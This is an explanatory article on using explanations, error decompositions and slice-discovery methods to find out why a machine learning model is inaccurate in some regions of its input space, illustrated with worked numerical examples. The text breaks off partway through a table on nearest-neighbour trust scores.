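# Using explanations to find out why a model is inaccurate in part of its input space

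## Three reasons a model does badly in one region

In supervised learning, a computer fits a model to training examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a house's floor area and age) with an output, or label (its sale price). The model then predicts the output for any new input. Developers usually judge a model by its average error on test examples that were not used in training, but a low average can hide large errors on some kinds of input. A model that prices terraced houses to within a few per cent may be very inaccurate for farmhouses. A weak region is a part of the input space (the set of all possible inputs) where the model's error is clearly above its average.

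In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found that the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients differed by as much as 20% between demographic groups. They argued that developers should find the source of such a gap before they constrain the model to treat the groups alike, because a constraint can reduce accuracy, whereas the only drawback of better data is its cost. The source may be sparse sampling, label noise or a complicated relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

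### The causes and their repairs

Sparse sampling means that too few training examples lie in or near the region to fix the model's predictions there. The remedy is to collect more examples from the region itself. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved this with a simple case in which every training input is at x = 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At x = 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the labels at x = 0. Even a million more examples at x = 0 would not reduce the uncertainty about the label at x = 1, but a single example at x = 1 removes that uncertainty. In a variant where a fraction η of the examples falls at x = 1, the number of examples a developer needs grows as 1/η. So if one new house in ten thousand is a farmhouse, ordinary data collection will barely improve predictions for farmhouses until it has added roughly ten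 thousand houses.

Errors in a region with little data do not necessarily mean the model is poor. *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts consumer spending. Its mistakes about millionaires, who are rare in the data, may not be due to any deficiency in the model. Mistakes about middle-class consumers would be more worrying.

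Label noise is random or systematic error in the recorded outputs. For example, a sensor drifts, two annotators disagree about an image, or a clerk mistypes a price. The remedy is to take a more accurate reading or to average several readings of the same thing. If the errors in k readings are independent and have equal variance, the average has 1/k the variance of a single reading. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) discusses measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler, and warns that averaging relies on assumptions about how the errors behave. A ruler with a worn end, for instance, makes every reading, and therefore the average, too long by the same amount.

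Some scatter in the outputs comes from a missing feature rather than from recording errors. Two houses of the same age and floor area may sell for different prices because one of them looks onto a park. Recording prices more carefully will not remove this scatter, but adding the view from the window as a feature lets the model predict the difference.

A complicated relationship is a real link between inputs and output that the chosen model is too simple, or too little trained, to capture. The remedy is a more flexible model or a different way of training it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish these two causes. Approximation error is the error that remains even in the best model of the chosen type, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Estimation bias comes from finite training sets and from regularization, the penalties and other restraints that developers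 put on training so that a model does not fit noise. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention in deep learning, because large neural networks can in principle approximate almost any function but may still fail to do so in practice.

Mistaking one cause for another leads to the wrong fix. More training examples won't let a linear model fit a curved relationship, and a more flexible model tends to fit the noise in a region where the labels are noisy.

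### Noise, bias and variance

Statistics has an old way of splitting a model's error into parts, and the parts correspond fairly well to these causes. The usual citation in machine learning is Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, from 1992. Fix one input x. Let Y be a new reading of the output there, f(x) the true mean output, and ŷ(x) the model's prediction, which depends on the training set that happened to come up. The error is then a sum of three pieces:

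$$Y - \hat y = (Y - f) + (f - \mathbb{E}\hat y) + (\mathbb{E}\hat y - \hat y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}\hat y$ is the average prediction over all the training sets that could have come up. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, square this and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the scatter in a new reading averages to zero and is independent of the training set, and because the predictions' deviations from their own mean also average to zero. What remains is

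$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}\hat y - f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the scatter of the output itself and doesn't depend on the model. If a developer trained the same kind of model on thousands of fresh training sets, bias would be the gap between the average prediction and the true mean, and variance would be how widely the individual predictions scatter around their average.

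Sparse sampling mainly increases the variance part of a model's error, label noise the noise part, and a complicated relationship the squared bias. Chen and colleagues use these same links to choose a fix when a model serves one group worse than another. If the groups differ in variance, they recommend collecting more samples. A difference in bias suggests that the model class is not flexible enough to fit both groups, and a difference in noise can be reduced only by measuring additional variables.

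The correspondence is not exact. Noise in the training labels also changes the fitted model, so it adds to the variance term as well as the noise term. A small training set can also produce bias, because developers regularize more heavily when data are scarce.

Even random errors in yes-or-no labels can bias a model, as Gruber and colleagues show. A model trained on faulty labels learns the true probability of "yes", plus the probability of a false "yes", minus the probability of a false "no". Suppose the true probability at some input is 0.9 and a careless annotator flips one label in ten regardless of the answer. False "yes" labels then have probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and false "no" labels 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the model learns 0.82. A larger training set does not shrink this bias. If the same annotator labels the test data, the error score will not show the bias, because the model agrees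 with the faulty labels on average.

For classifiers scored by counting mistakes, the three terms do not simply add up to the expected error. In the version of the decomposition that Chen and colleagues use, variance raises the expected error only where the model's majority prediction over many training sets is the best available one. Where the majority prediction is wrong, variance lowers the expected error, because some training sets produce a model that gets the right answer by chance.

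### Three regions with the same error

A straight-line fit is simple enough to put numbers on all of this. Suppose the model fits a line to n training points with inputs x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, the truth really is a line, and the noise variance σ² is the same everywhere. The variance of the prediction at an input x is σ²h, where h is the leverage:

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

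Leverage, h, measures how far x lies from the bulk of the training inputs, and so how strongly noise in the training labels affects the prediction there. It is at most 1 at the training inputs, where it averages 2/n for a straight line fitted to n points, but it can grow without limit as a new input moves away from the data. With the noise in the new reading included, the expected squared error is σ²(1 + h), where σ² is the noise variance. The textbook formula in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* is based on this quantity.

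Penn State's example uses a line to predict skin cancer deaths from latitude. Leverage is close to its minimum at 40 degrees north, because the mean latitude in the data is about 39.5 degrees. Even there, the 95% interval for a single place runs from about 111 to 189 deaths per 10 million people. Data from more locations would narrow it very little, because death rates would still vary between places at the same latitude.

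Now take three regions, each with its own straight-line fit.

In region A the true function is linear and the noise variance is 0.2, but there are only two training points, at x = 0 and x = 1, and the test point is at x = 2. The mean input is 0.5 and Sxx is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so h = 1/2 + 1.5²/0.5 = 5 and the variance of the prediction is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. We can check this directly, since the line through the two points predicts, at x = 2, twice the reading at 1 minus the reading at 0, which has variance (4 + 1) × 0.2. Adding the noise variance gives an expected squared error of 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2.

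The true relationship in region B is also linear. The region has 100 evenly spaced training points, so the average leverage is only 0.02, but the noise variance is 1.18. The prediction is good, with a variance of about 0.02, but the readings scatter widely around it.

Region C has 100 evenly spaced points and a noise variance of 0.2. The true function there is a wave of amplitude √2 with many cycles, and the best line runs roughly through its middle. The squared bias is zero where the wave crosses the line and 2 at the crests and troughs. Its average is half the squared amplitude, or about 1.0.

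| Region | Training points | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (test at x = 2) | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| B (average over region) | 100 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| C (average over region) | 100 | 0.20 | about 1.00 | under 0.01 | about 1.20 |

All three regions have an error score of 1.2, so a developer can't tell from the score alone that they need different repairs. The regions also respond differently to changes in the data or the model.

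Region A looks suspicious because it has only two training points, though the count alone does not prove much. A line through two points leaves no residuals (the gaps between the readings and the fit), and the usual estimate of the noise variance divides by n − 2, which here is zero. The data in region A therefore do not show how noisy the region is, or whether the relationship stays straight beyond x = 1. Penn State allows its formula only when the input is within the range of the data and the relationship is linear. Region A breaks the range condition, and the calculation works because the example assumes that the true relationship is linear. In a real data set, a thinly sampled region might well contain a wave too.

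Regions B and C are harder to tell apart because both have plenty of points and a mean squared residual around the line close to 1.2. A plot of the residuals would show the wave when there is only one input feature, but no such plot exists for thirty features, and a wave along some combination of them can look like scatter.

The decomposition does not solve this, because f(x) is unknown for real data. Chen and colleagues note that developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but that noise and bias are difficult to estimate when the inputs are continuous or have many features. Without further assumptions about the data, no method's estimate of the noise is guaranteed to converge to the true value.

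### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning papers often describe these causes in terms of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from scatter in the output that more examples of the same kind cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the relationship between input and output, and suitable further data can reduce it. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the noise term, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else.

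Even with that definition, the boundary depends on which features somebody has recorded. The roll of a die is pure chance to a player, and nearly predictable to a physicist who has measured its starting position and spin. If Z is a feature missing from the data, the noise splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x, Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x])^2\big]$$

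The left part is the scatter that would remain if Z were in the data, and the right part is the error from leaving Z out. Region B could be a case of this. Suppose half of its examples have an unrecorded property that puts their output 1 above the average, the other half lack it and are 1 below, and the remaining scatter has a variance of 0.18. The total variance is then 1.18. Someone who has only the original features should call all of it aleatoric, while someone who can record the property should call most of it epistemic.

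Variance and noise are easy to classify in this scheme. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), for example, assigns variance to epistemic uncertainty and noise to aleatoric uncertainty. Squared bias is harder to classify. It is epistemic by Gruber and colleagues' definition, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also describes bias and variance as the traditional sources of epistemic uncertainty, because better modelling choices could reduce both. But many people understand epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and more data does not remove bias from a model of the wrong type. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that such bias persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training, and classifies it separately as systematic epistemic uncertainty.

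Bias can also raise the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty when it should raise the epistemic estimate. Jiménez and colleagues tested this with one input between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.4, the true function goes through more than seven full swings and the noise is close to zero. Above 0.4, the function is simple and the noise grows steadily. They trained an ensemble of ten neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicted a mean and a noise variance for every input. The average noise variance was the aleatoric estimate, and the disagreement between the means was the epistemic estimate. Below 0.4, regularization kept the networks from recovering the true function. The aleatoric estimate was far too high, and the epistemic estimate stayed low even though the prediction was plainly wrong.

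A network that learns its noise variance from its own squared errors cannot distinguish noise in the labels from its own systematic error. In region C, using this procedure with a straight line for the mean would give a noise variance near 1.2, when the true value is 0.2. A developer who trusted that estimate would try to improve the readings.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the two-way split. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves a similar result, that a model which meets a condition called "epistemic calibration" cannot encode bias in the spread of its predictions. But it holds that users can still trust such a model locally.

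### Kinds of explanation

Besides uncertainty estimates, explainable machine learning gives developers several other kinds of information about a weak region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), treats methods that trace a prediction to input features separately from methods that trace it to training examples.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of a prediction, an error or an uncertainty. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games: a feature's share is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. Write v(S) for the model's average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With p features in all, the share of feature i is

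$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a model's average predicted house price is 200 (in thousands). For one house, the figure is 260 given only its floor area, 190 given only its age, and 230 given both. Floor area contributes +60 if it comes first and 230 − 190 = +40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +50. Age contributes −10 if it comes first and −30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −20. The two values add up to 30, the difference between this house's prediction and the average. Replacing the prediction in v(S) with the model's error or uncertainty attributes that quantity to the features in the same way.

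Explanation by similar examples shows a prediction alongside the training examples whose inputs are most like the one being predicted, with their labels. Influence instead estimates how much a prediction or loss would change if one training example were removed or given less weight. The most similar example is often influential, but distant examples can be too. In region A, the reading at x = 0 is the farther of the two from the test input, but its weight in the prediction is −1, so raising it by one unit lowers the prediction by one unit. Regional effect curves show how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, with a separate curve for each part of the input space so that opposite effects in different parts do not cancel out.

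Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation, if any, reveals why a model does badly in a region. Some expect that a good description of where the errors fall, in terms of the input features, will suggest what is wrong there. Others would look at neighbouring examples, where thin coverage and contradictory labels should be directly visible. Still others would separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, or trace the error to the training examples that contributed to it. Sceptics think that explanations only suggest possible causes, and that a developer has to change the data or the model and see whether the error changes.

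*Why is the prediction wrong?* (2023) tries to automate the diagnosis by training a second classifier to label each prediction as "Good Prediction", "Weak Model" or "Data Mixed-Up". It has no label for errors caused by sparse sampling. To get training cases with a known cause, the method weakens the model on cleaned data to produce "Weak Model" errors, and drops features until the classes overlap to produce "Data Mixed-Up" errors.

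The disagreement is partly about whether label noise (region B) can be told apart from a complicated relationship (region C) without new readings of the same inputs or strong assumptions about the truth. It is also about whether people name the right cause more often with an explanation than without one.

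## Describing weak regions and errors by their features

Describing a weak region by its features is useful because people can then explain the errors with knowledge that isn't in the data. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and make many mistakes on patients without a chest drain. A doctor who hears this can see what is wrong, because drains are part of the treatment. They appear in many of the training images that show a collapsed lung, and the models learned to detect drains. The paper collects thirteen such cases from earlier work. In one, melanoma detectors relied on the ink marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious moles. In another, speech recognition was less accurate for African American speakers, who were under-represented in the training recordings.

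Supporters of this view expect that someone who knows how the data was produced will recognise the cause of the errors once the features are known, so the features do not have to identify the cause on their own. An overall error score or a list of a thousand separate mistakes does not help that person find the cause.

### Searching for groups with many errors

An error slice is a describable group of examples on which the model does worse than average. Developers search for slices in examples held out of training. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes they make there carry little information about new inputs.

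When the features are columns in a table, a developer can compute the error separately for each range of a feature. Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021), in *Beyond Average Performance*, do this with cross-validation. They train the model on all but one part of the data, predict the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. In one example, a classifier that labels breast tumours as benign or malignant made 16 errors in 675 cases, or 2.4%. Torgo and colleagues split the cases by a cell measurement scored from 1 to 10 and concluded that the model underperforms for scores of 5 to 7.

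That conclusion rests on few cases. Scores 5, 6 and 7 have 19, 22 and 16 cases, with two errors each. If the true error rate were 2.4% everywhere, a group of that size would contain two or more errors between 5% and 10% of the time, and this feature alone has ten groups. Pooling the three scores gives stronger evidence, with six errors in 57 cases where about 1.4 would be expected. But anyone who chooses which groups to pool after seeing where the errors fell can always find a pool that looks bad. The plot also shows no errors for scores 9 and 10, but they have only 73 cases, and at the average error rate that would happen about 17% of the time.

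A wider search turns up many more false groups. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs, at random, and a developer has 500 test examples with 30 features. The developer cuts each feature into five equal ranges and looks at every pair of features. This gives 435 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 10,875 groups of about 20 examples. The chance that a group of 20 has five or more errors is 4.3%, so the search will find around 470 groups with an error rate of 25% or higher, none of which is a real weak region. Someone with domain knowledge could probably invent a plausible explanation for several of them.

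Testing each candidate group on new examples guards against false groups. A false group's error rate falls back to about 10%, while a real weak region's stays high. The test requires more examples from the group, which are hardest to get where sampling is sparse.

Chen, Liang and colleagues met a similar problem in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), where they searched for regions that explain a model's predictions rather than its errors. Their score compares the model's outputs inside a region with its outputs outside. Wrong regions could score very high when only one input was sampled on each side, but with more samples the score peaked sharply near the right region.

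### Slices in images and recordings

Pixels make poor descriptions, so slice discovery for images needs another set of features. Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. The first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content. The embeddings come from models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and a matching phrase similar embeddings.

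Domino then sorts the held-out examples into groups by fitting a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. Write zᵢ for the embedding of example i, yᵢ for its label, ŷᵢ for the model's prediction and Sⱼ for group j. The fit maximizes

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image content. A high γ gives groups that share one type of error, such as false alarms, and a low γ gives groups whose images look more alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, fitted 25 groups and kept those where the predictions differed most from the labels.

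Domino's last step is to describe each group with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best match for a group of dog pictures could simply be "dog".

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 models on data in which they had planted a weak slice. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). They counted a model only if it was more than ten percentage points less accurate on the planted slice than elsewhere.

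| Slice | Planted fault | Models | Exact name ranked first (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% |
| Correlation | The label has a correlation of 0.2–0.8 with another attribute | 706 | 41.0% |
| Noisy label | Each label in a subclass is wrong with a probability of 1–30% | 327 | 39.0% |

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The last column shows how often it ranked the slice's exact name, or a synonym, above thousands of other phrases. Some misses may not be failures of the method, because a trained model can have real weak slices besides the planted one, and finding those doesn't count as a success.

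The rare and noisy-label slices correspond to sparse sampling and label noise, respectively. A correlation slice, such as collapsed lungs without drains, is also partly a case of sparse sampling, because relatively few examples break the correlation. The model can do well on the rest by relying on the correlated attribute. None of the planted faults was a relationship too complicated for the model, so the benchmark provides no evidence about that cause.

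Yu and colleagues improved on Domino with a method that looks for compact groups. They link each held-out example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and give example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. They then choose the weights that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

Here lᵢ is the model's loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The left-hand sum favours examples with large errors and the double sum favours examples that are neighbours of each other. The constraint limits the slice to a fraction α of the n examples. Because the method needs only a loss, it also works for tasks other than classification.

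Yu and colleagues checked what percentage of the ten examples ranked highest by each method belonged to the planted slice, using 886 of the benchmark's settings. For rare slices, it was 61% with the compactness method and 53% with Domino. For noisy-label slices, it was 61% and 52%, and for correlation slices, 47% and 36%.

A correct description of a slice does not identify why the model fails on it, as the EEG models show most clearly. In three of the settings, a seizure detector did badly on young patients, who formed a rare slice in one setting, a correlation slice in another and a noisy-label slice in the third. Domino correctly described all three slices with phrases from medical reports that mentioned young age. These descriptions did not help in choosing between recruiting more young patients and having their recordings relabelled.

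People who read such descriptions can also infer different causes. Yu and colleagues applied their method to a pedestrian detector for driving scenes and found a slice of night-time images where average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 54%, compared with 71% overall. They attributed the gap to poor light, which makes people harder to recognise. Eyuboglu and colleagues use night-time photographs as a typical example of a rare slice, which suggests rarity as another cause. Both explanations are plausible, and so is a third, that annotators missed pedestrians in the dark and the labels are wrong.

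Similarly, suppose a model of house prices is inaccurate on a slice of farmhouses more than a century old. An estate agent would find any of three explanations believable. Few of these farmhouses may have been sold. The recorded prices may include farmland in some sales but not in others. Or age may lower the price of a neglected farmhouse and raise the price of a restored one, which a model with a single effect for age cannot capture.

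A defender of the view can answer that most of the diagnosis is still finished once we have the description, because it narrows an unlimited search to a few checks. Someone who knows that the slice is old farmhouses can count them, look up some of the sale contracts, and ask whether condition matters. That seems to me the right account of how slices are useful, but it means that the diagnosis comes from the checks rather than the description.

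Looking at the examples in a slice sometimes reveals problems that its description misses. Yu and colleagues examined errors on celebrity photographs labelled "not blond". Both Domino's slice and the photographs with the largest losses included women whose hair was plainly blond. Anyone who sees these photographs can tell that the labels are wrong, but knowing only that they show women would not be enough.

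### Concepts inside the model

Domino's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may have nothing to do with how the faulty model reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models. In these models, a concept encoder predicts whether the image has each of a list of properties, such as "blond hair" or "digit on the left is 1". A label predictor then computes the label from those predictions alone.

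This structure lets a developer change a concept by hand and see how the label changes. CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the concepts that most affect the model's wrong predictions. It groups the wrongly classified held-out examples by their predicted values for those concepts, then describes each group by the concepts that matter most for membership. On four image data sets with known weak slices, between 78% and 100% of the ten top-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, compared with between 41% and 86% for Domino on the same models.

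The two stages also show where in the model an error arises. In one data set, each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the label is their sum. One slice contained images in which the model mistook a 3 on the right for a 2 but added correctly, so it answered 5 instead of 6.

In another slice, made up of images of two 1s, the model recognised both digits correctly but got the sum wrong. Konforti and colleagues had coloured 90% of such pairs red, so the uncoloured pairs in this slice were rare. The encoder had been trained on many 1s in both the left and right positions, combined with other digits, but the label predictor had been trained on few uncoloured pairs of 1s. A model that classifies faces as male or female had a similar slice. Men with blond hair and without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the men, while women with the same features made up about 22% of the women.

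Konforti and colleagues treat this pattern, correct concepts with a wrong label, as a clear sign of under-representation. It is the most specific sign that any slice method offers, because it excludes errors in recognising the concepts, but it can have other causes. If a clerk recorded the sum of 2 and 3 as 4, a model that recognised both concepts and answered 5 would be marked wrong. A label predictor that is too simple would also produce the pattern. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A predictor that only adds up a weight for each concept will be wrong for at least one of the four combinations, however many examples of it the training set contains. In these examples, counts confirmed under-representation as the cause by showing how rare the combinations were, and a developer should make that count before collecting more data.

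The method also requires someone to supply concept labels that cover whatever distinguishes the weak region. To help developers choose which slices to inspect, Konforti and colleagues rank them by a score that includes the factor 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the number of errors in the slice and τ is a constant. With τ = 20, a slice of five errors keeps only 22% of its score. This helps keep groups that arose by chance from ranking highly, but it also lowers the ranking of small groups, where sparse sampling is most likely.

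### Ranges that would have given a reasonable prediction

When a model predicts a number, such as sales, an ordinary list of important features does little to explain why a particular prediction was far off. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) studied a model that predicts monthly sales for the stores of Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. They listed the five most important features for each prediction using LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simple linear model. The lists for large errors looked much like the lists for reasonable predictions. Advertising costs, for example, had a share of 18.8% in the lists for large errors and 18.7% in the lists for reasonable predictions.

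Lucic and colleagues built contrastive explanations, which show why a prediction had a large error instead of a reasonable one. They count an error as large if it exceeds the upper quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. For each important feature, the method draws thousands of replacement values from the range that is normal among reasonable predictions. It keeps the values that would have brought the model's prediction close enough to the recorded sales, and reports their mean, plus or minus one standard deviation, as a range. In one example, a store had 9,628 contract hours where the range was 4,140 to 6,565, and four of its other features were also above their ranges.

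A small example shows what goes into such a range. Suppose a model predicts sales of €1,000 a month for each square metre of floor. A store of 2,400 square metres gets a prediction of €2.4 million, but its recorded sales are €1.5 million. The threshold for a large error is €300,000. The method draws floor areas evenly between 600 and 2,000 square metres, and keeps those that give a prediction between €1.2 and €1.8 million, which are the areas from 1,200 to 1,800. Their mean is 1,500 and their standard deviation is 600/√12, or about 173. The explanation is then:

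| Feature | Value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area (m²) | 2,400 | 1,327–1,673 |

The row in the table doesn't show what caused the large error, because the calculation uses only the model, the recorded sales and the range of values to draw from. A natural explanation is that the store is unusually large and the model had too few large stores to learn from. Lucic and colleagues assume a cause of this kind, that large errors come from feature values that were uncommon in training. But the row would be exactly the same if the store really sold €2.5 million and somebody typed €1.5 million. It would also be the same if the training data contained many large stores, sales levelled off above 2,000 square metres, and the model could only fit a straight line. The range gives the floor areas at which the model would have predicted about €1.5 million, and these are not necessarily the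 floor areas where the model is reliable.

Lucic and colleagues checked their assumption on the retailer's data. Among predictions with large errors, 48% had values outside the range for all five of the most important features, compared with 24% of reasonable predictions. Unusual values are therefore more common among large errors, but they don't reliably separate them from reasonable predictions. The method's user study tested whether people could use such a table to predict and change the model's output, not whether they could name the cause of an error.

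### When a feature's effect differs within a region

The outputs described so far show little about complicated relationships, but regional effect curves show more. To draw a curve, a developer takes a single example, varies one feature while holding the others fixed, and plots the model's prediction. Repeating this for every example gives one curve per example, and their average is the partial dependence plot, a common summary of a feature's effect. Opposite effects can cancel out in that average but remain visible in the separate curves.

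*VINE* (Britton, 2019) groups curves with similar slopes and then looks for the one condition that best separates each group from the rest. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the average curve for the hour of day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a group of curves without this pattern and described it with a single condition, that the day is not a working day. As a check, Britton ran the same procedure on random groups, and the resulting conditions described those groups far less accurately.

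More recent work measures how much the curves differ. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, a 2026 paper,

 defines the heterogeneity of a feature as the typical distance between the individual curves and their average:

$$H(x_i) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x_i, X_{-i}) - \mu(x_i))^2\big]}$$

Here h is the effect of feature i at the value xᵢ for one example, X₋ᵢ is that example's other features, and μ is the average effect. The 2026 paper also uses a model of bicycle rentals, which adds 246 rentals at 8 am on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. If the two kinds of day were equally common, the average effect at that hour would be +62 and every curve would be 184 away from it, so H would be 184. Splitting the data by working day reduces H at that hour to zero.

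High heterogeneity means that the feature interacts with others, so a model that gives each feature a single fixed effect will be systematically wrong. In the paper's demonstration with 1,000 artificial examples, the output follows a sine curve in one feature when a second feature is positive, and a cosine curve when it is negative. A model with one curve per feature explained 73% of the variance, while a model with a separate curve for each case explained 99%. When the choice of curve depended on two other features, the figures were 48% and 99%. Both models had the same inputs and number of examples, with no label noise, so the gap came from the form of the model.

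Diverging curves are therefore the best evidence that feature-based explanations can give of a complicated relationship. But the curves must come from a flexible model, because they describe the fitted model rather than the world. A straight-line model like the one in region C has parallel curves whatever the true relationship is, and the 2026 method cannot find an interaction that its flexible reference model missed. Even a flexible model would show no heterogeneity in region C if the wave depended on only one feature, because every example would then have the same wavy curve. In that case, the developer should compare the average curve with the straight line.

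Gaps in the data can also make curves diverge. When Britton varied the month in the bicycle model, predictions for spring days moved to the second half of the year were markedly lower than the average curve. No spring days fall in December, so the model had no examples of that combination and was extrapolating. A developer who mistook the divergence for a real interaction would build a more flexible model to fit combinations that do not occur.

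Label noise can have a similar effect, since a flexible model may fit chance differences between groups. Refitting on different parts of the data is a partial check. When the 2026 method was refitted on five overlapping parts of each of 24 data sets, all five fits agreed for 77% of the features on whether the effect differed between regions. For the other 23%, a developer who fitted the model only once could have reached the opposite conclusion with a slightly different sample.

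## Comparing a bad prediction with similar training examples

A developer who knows that a model misprices old farmhouses still has to count the farmhouses in the training set and check their recorded prices. The developer can do both by looking up the training examples most similar to a bad prediction. People who favour this approach think a prediction deserves trust when similar training examples exist and agree with it. When a prediction fails that test, they expect to learn the cause from whether similar examples are missing or disagree with it.

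Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, divide the test into two criteria, which they trace to work from 1992. A prediction meets the density criterion for reliability if the training data contain examples similar to the new input, and the local fit criterion if the model has small errors on those examples. A lack of similar examples suggests sparse sampling, while large errors on plentiful similar examples suggest noisy labels or a complicated relationship between inputs and outputs.

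Checking how well a model fits nearby training examples helps to find bad predictions. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) tested each forecast using the model's average absolute error on the three nearest training points. Forecasts that failed the test had a root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) 0.6 to 1.5 times greater than average.

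But local fit is little evidence of accuracy when a model reproduces its training examples exactly. The line does this in region A, yet its expected squared error at the test point is six times the noise variance.

### Distance from the neighbours and disagreement with them

*To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (de Bie, Lucic and Haned, 2021) applies this view to models that predict a number. Its method, RETRO-VIZ, can be used before the true output is known, for example when a retailer is deciding whether to rely on a sales forecast, whereas the ranges of reasonable values described earlier require the true output. RETRO-VIZ extends a score from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) that measures how well a classifier agrees with a nearest-neighbour rule.

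The method first drops the tenth of the training examples on which the model has the largest absolute errors. From the rest, it picks the K examples closest to the new input by Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance with each feature as an axis. It then computes two quantities:

$$d_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert x - x_k\rVert, \qquad d_2 = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k - \hat y\,\right|$$

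Here x is the new input, ŷ is the model's prediction for it, and xₖ and yₖ are the input and output of neighbour k. So d₁ is the average distance to the neighbours, and d₂ is the gap between the prediction and their mean outcome. The score combines them as

$$R = -\big(\beta d_1 + (1-\beta)d_2\big)$$

with β = 0.5 by default. A lower score means a less trustworthy prediction. An optional step rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

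Finally, the method draws a plot with one vertical axis for each feature and one for the output. Each neighbour is a line across the axes, and so is the new example with its prediction.

Suppose a model predicts sales for two new stores, with K = 3 and every quantity in standard deviations from its mean:

| | Distances to neighbours | d₁ | Neighbours' mean sales | Predicted sales | d₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
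| Store P | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −2.05 |
| Store Q | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 | −2.05 |

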